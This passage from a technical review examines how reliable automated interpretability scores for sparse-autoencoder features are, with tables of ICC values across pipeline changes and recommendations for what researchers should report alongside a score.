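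Van der Ben and colleagues measured the ICC for SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time. For the redrawn texts, they made five random selections of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest. They also compared two explainers, three rewordings of each label, and four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code. In each cell, the value for Pythia comes before the value for Apertus:

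| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection scores are very stable when the explainer or the wording changes, but not when the texts change. Fuzzing scores are the least stable when the wording changes. Low stability across texts is harder to interpret, because a feature for legal language may really behave differently on computer code. But simulation scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where a real difference in the feature's behavior is a less likely explanation.

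The near-zero ICCs for simulation are probably due partly to something about each selection that shifted the scores of all features in the same way. On Pythia, the average score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five selections. With more than 200 features, independent random selections should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. Apertus had almost the same sequence of averages, which also suggests a shared cause. The selections might, for example, have used the same ranks in the same order for every feature. Removing the shared shift would raise the ICC only to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, so the scores of individual features would still be unreliable. The prompt also asked for one number per text instead of one per token, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's original method.

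Redrawing the texts also gave the explainer new examples, so both the label and the test could change, though the labels usually stayed similar. For one Pythia feature, the five labels were nearly identical, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. To validate one published label, a researcher should keep it fixed and redraw only the test texts.

Detection's ICC is low for redrawn texts partly because the test is so small. With ten active and ten inactive texts, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features was only about 0.05 too, so a single answer could move a typical feature past many others. If redraws are independent, the reliability of an average over m of them is

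$$\frac{m\cdot\text{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Reaching 0.75 would take 14 redraws from a starting value of 0.18, or 40 from 0.07. Ten redraws from 0.18 would give about 0.69 and use 200 texts, as many as the test by Paulo and colleagues.

In this experiment, even a perfectly repeatable detection score would provide little evidence about weak activations, because the active texts were always among a feature's 10 strongest, or its 100 strongest when they were redrawn.

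### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five selections of texts, but the ten highest-scoring features in one selection typically shared about one feature with the ten highest in another. Someone who uses these scores to pick the best-labelled features for steering or close study would therefore pick almost entirely different ones with a new selection of texts.

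The list of best features can change even when the ICC is good. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer on Pythia, detection had an ICC of 0.75, but the two lists of ten best features again shared only one. Many features probably tied near the top, since the scores come in steps of 0.05. When they changed the wording, about nine of the ten stayed on the list.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check that requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice as much overlap between top lists as chance would produce. The comparison of explainers passes both thresholds, but even one shared feature is 2.6 times the chance level, so the overlap threshold is too lenient for selecting individual features. Reporting how many of the ten features recur would be more informative.

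The instability also affects comparisons between SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute at most 15% of the variance in any score to the type of SAE, and usually 3% or less. The rest comes from the corpus, the selection of texts, the explainer and the wording. These shares depend on which options the researchers compared, but they mean a small difference between two papers' scores could easily come from their pipelines. Chanin found related problems in SAEBench by rescoring the same SAE with new random seeds, among other tests. Two of the benchmark's metrics failed several tests at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them.

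### Should researchers still use fuzzing?

Fuzzing had the best agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This is hard to reconcile with an ICC of about 0.25 for reworded labels. Random error limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

$$|r|\le\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

With a reliability of 0.25, fuzzing could correlate with human ratings at no more than 0.5, even if those ratings were perfectly reliable. A correlation of 0.69 requires a reliability of at least 0.48. The limit is approximate here because it strictly applies to ordinary correlations, and because the agreement could be inflated if people and the scorer judged the same texts. Still, fuzzing was probably more reliable in that comparison than in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment.

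The two tests also differed. Van der Ben and colleagues placed wrong marks inside active texts, a design in which EleutherAI's scorer had also missed most of the errors. Their average fuzzing scores were 0.51 to 0.57, compared with medians of about 0.76 for Paulo and colleagues. When a scorer does little better than guessing, its results are mostly noise and can't repeat reliably.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against that version of fuzzing and weaker evidence against fuzzing in general. Researchers can keep using fuzzing if the scores are well above chance, remain so when the label is reworded, and don't depend on the number or position of the marks. Detection is a useful second measure because it doesn't need marks.

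### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected texts, the number of redraws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Chen adds the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items and, for simulation, the within-sequence part of the correlation. Both lists are worth following, but neither covers everything a reader needs to judge a single label. Here is what a fuller report might look like for the "don't stop" feature, with invented results:

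| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", fixed before the test |
| Corpus | 10 million tokens of web text, none of them seen by the explainer |
| Active texts | 20 from each activation decile, with the activation at a random position |
| Inactive texts | 200 random texts and 200 that contain "stop" |
| Models | Name and version of the explainer and scorer, with their prompts |
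| Detection, balanced accuracy | 0.96 with random inactive texts, 0.91 with texts containing "stop" |
| Shuffled label | 0.50 with either set |
| Simpler label, "the word 'stop'" | 0.97 with random inactive texts, 0.50 with texts containing "stop" |
| Repeats | 0.89 to 0.93 over five new samples of texts containing "stop" |

Only the texts containing "stop" give a reason to prefer the longer label. For fuzzing, the report should state where the marks go in inactive texts and how well a rule based only on the marks performs. If the label is meant to show something the model learned, the report should also include results for a network with random weights.

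Small technical settings matter too, because they can make a good label look wrong. Language models often take input that starts with a special marker. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations without this marker, their median correlation with the published values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was present. Without it, the first real token had an internal state about 29 times as large as usual and received most of the SAE's activation.
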